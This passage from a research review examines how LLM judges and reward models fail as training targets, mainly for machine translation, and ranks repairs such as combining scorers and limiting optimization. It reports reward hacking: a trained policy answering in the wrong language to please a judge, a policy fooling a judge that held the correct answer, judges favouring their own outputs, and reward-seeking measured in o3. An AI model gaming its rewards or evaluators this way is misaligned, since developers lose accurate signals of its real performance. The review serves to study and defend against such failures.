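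TransRubric was far more consistent than people. When it scored a translation ten times, the standard deviation averaged 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 points across ten annotators. But ten runs of the same judge can repeat the same mistake, so this consistency is only weak evidence of accuracy.

A rubric may not stop a judge from favouring its own outputs either. For its main translation comparison, Tencent used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as one of TransRubric's two judges, and the reasoning version of that model came first with 94.1 points, two points ahead of any other. It came fourth under a different scoring method that used an OpenAI model as the judge. Favouritism would produce this difference, but the difference doesn't prove it, because the OpenAI model may have biases of its own.

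Those trials test measurement. Yang and colleagues ran the closest trial of such a judge as a training target, comparing several rewards for training a translation model with 7 billion parameters. Three of the scorers were trained on the same Chinese–English data: a Bradley–Terry reward model, a judge that reasoned about one translation at a time, and a judge that compared a whole group. The table gives average scores out of 100 from a separate LLM judge.

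| Reward | Chinese→English | English→seven other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 85.5 | 65.7 |
| Bradley–Terry reward model | 88.9 | 64.9 |
| Judge of single translations | 89.0 | 8.2 |
| Judge of whole groups | 89.9 | 83.9 |
| BLEURT, with human references | 88.2 | 82.0 |

The judge that scored translations one at a time did well on Chinese–English, but training with it led the policy to answer in English when the task asked for another language. The Bradley–Terry model encouraged the same fault. Comparing candidates side by side prevented it, perhaps because an answer in the wrong language stands out next to a proper translation. This works only if the group contains a better answer, since a judge that only ranks candidates will still reward the best of a bad group. BLEURT nearly matched the group judge, which suggests that an older metric with a good reference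 can still be a useful reward, although no people rated these translations.

A detailed rubric might have caught the language fault, but none of these studies trained a policy against one and then had people look for new faults. Existing evidence gives little reason to expect that a rubric would prevent new faults, since Zhao and colleagues' policy fooled a judge that had been given the correct answer.

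Checkable rewards are harder to exploit, as long as the check covers what developers want. The two simple tests in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' programming task didn't cover it. Even a thorough check can have side effects, such as the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3.

### Which repairs have the strongest evidence

This ranking gives the most weight to human judgments of the repaired system, then to controlled comparisons that use an automatic judge. It leaves out separate measurement, which doesn't change the outputs.

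| Rank | Repair | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patching known faults | Human judgments in two translation projects, and a very large effect on wrong-language output | Someone has to find and define each fault |
| 2 | Combining different scorers | Human ratings in six language pairs, and several reward-model trials with automatic judges | Shared errors remain |
| 3 | Limiting optimization | Labelers' preference for lightly trained summarizers | Limits real gains too |
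| 4 | Retraining on fresh labels | Routine use by two developers, and simulations | Repeats the annotators' mistakes |
| 5 | Rubrics | Good agreement with people in measurement | Little evidence under optimization |

Checkable rewards belong near the top of the ranking when the check covers the whole goal, as it can in mathematics, and near the bottom when it covers only a part that is easy to check.

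Reward-model developers already combine scorers and limit optimization, and they are ahead of metric researchers in collecting labels on the outputs of the system they are training. But the scorers they combine have been less varied. Coste's and Eisenstein's teams combined reward models that differed only through randomness in training, whereas the best translation combination mixed metrics with different designs and training data. The nearest equivalent would combine an LLM judge with reward models built on different base models and trained on labels from different groups of annotators.

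The other neglected lesson is to have people judge the repaired system. Neither team did, so their combinations may have produced answers that people would prefer, or only answers that another reward model scored higher.
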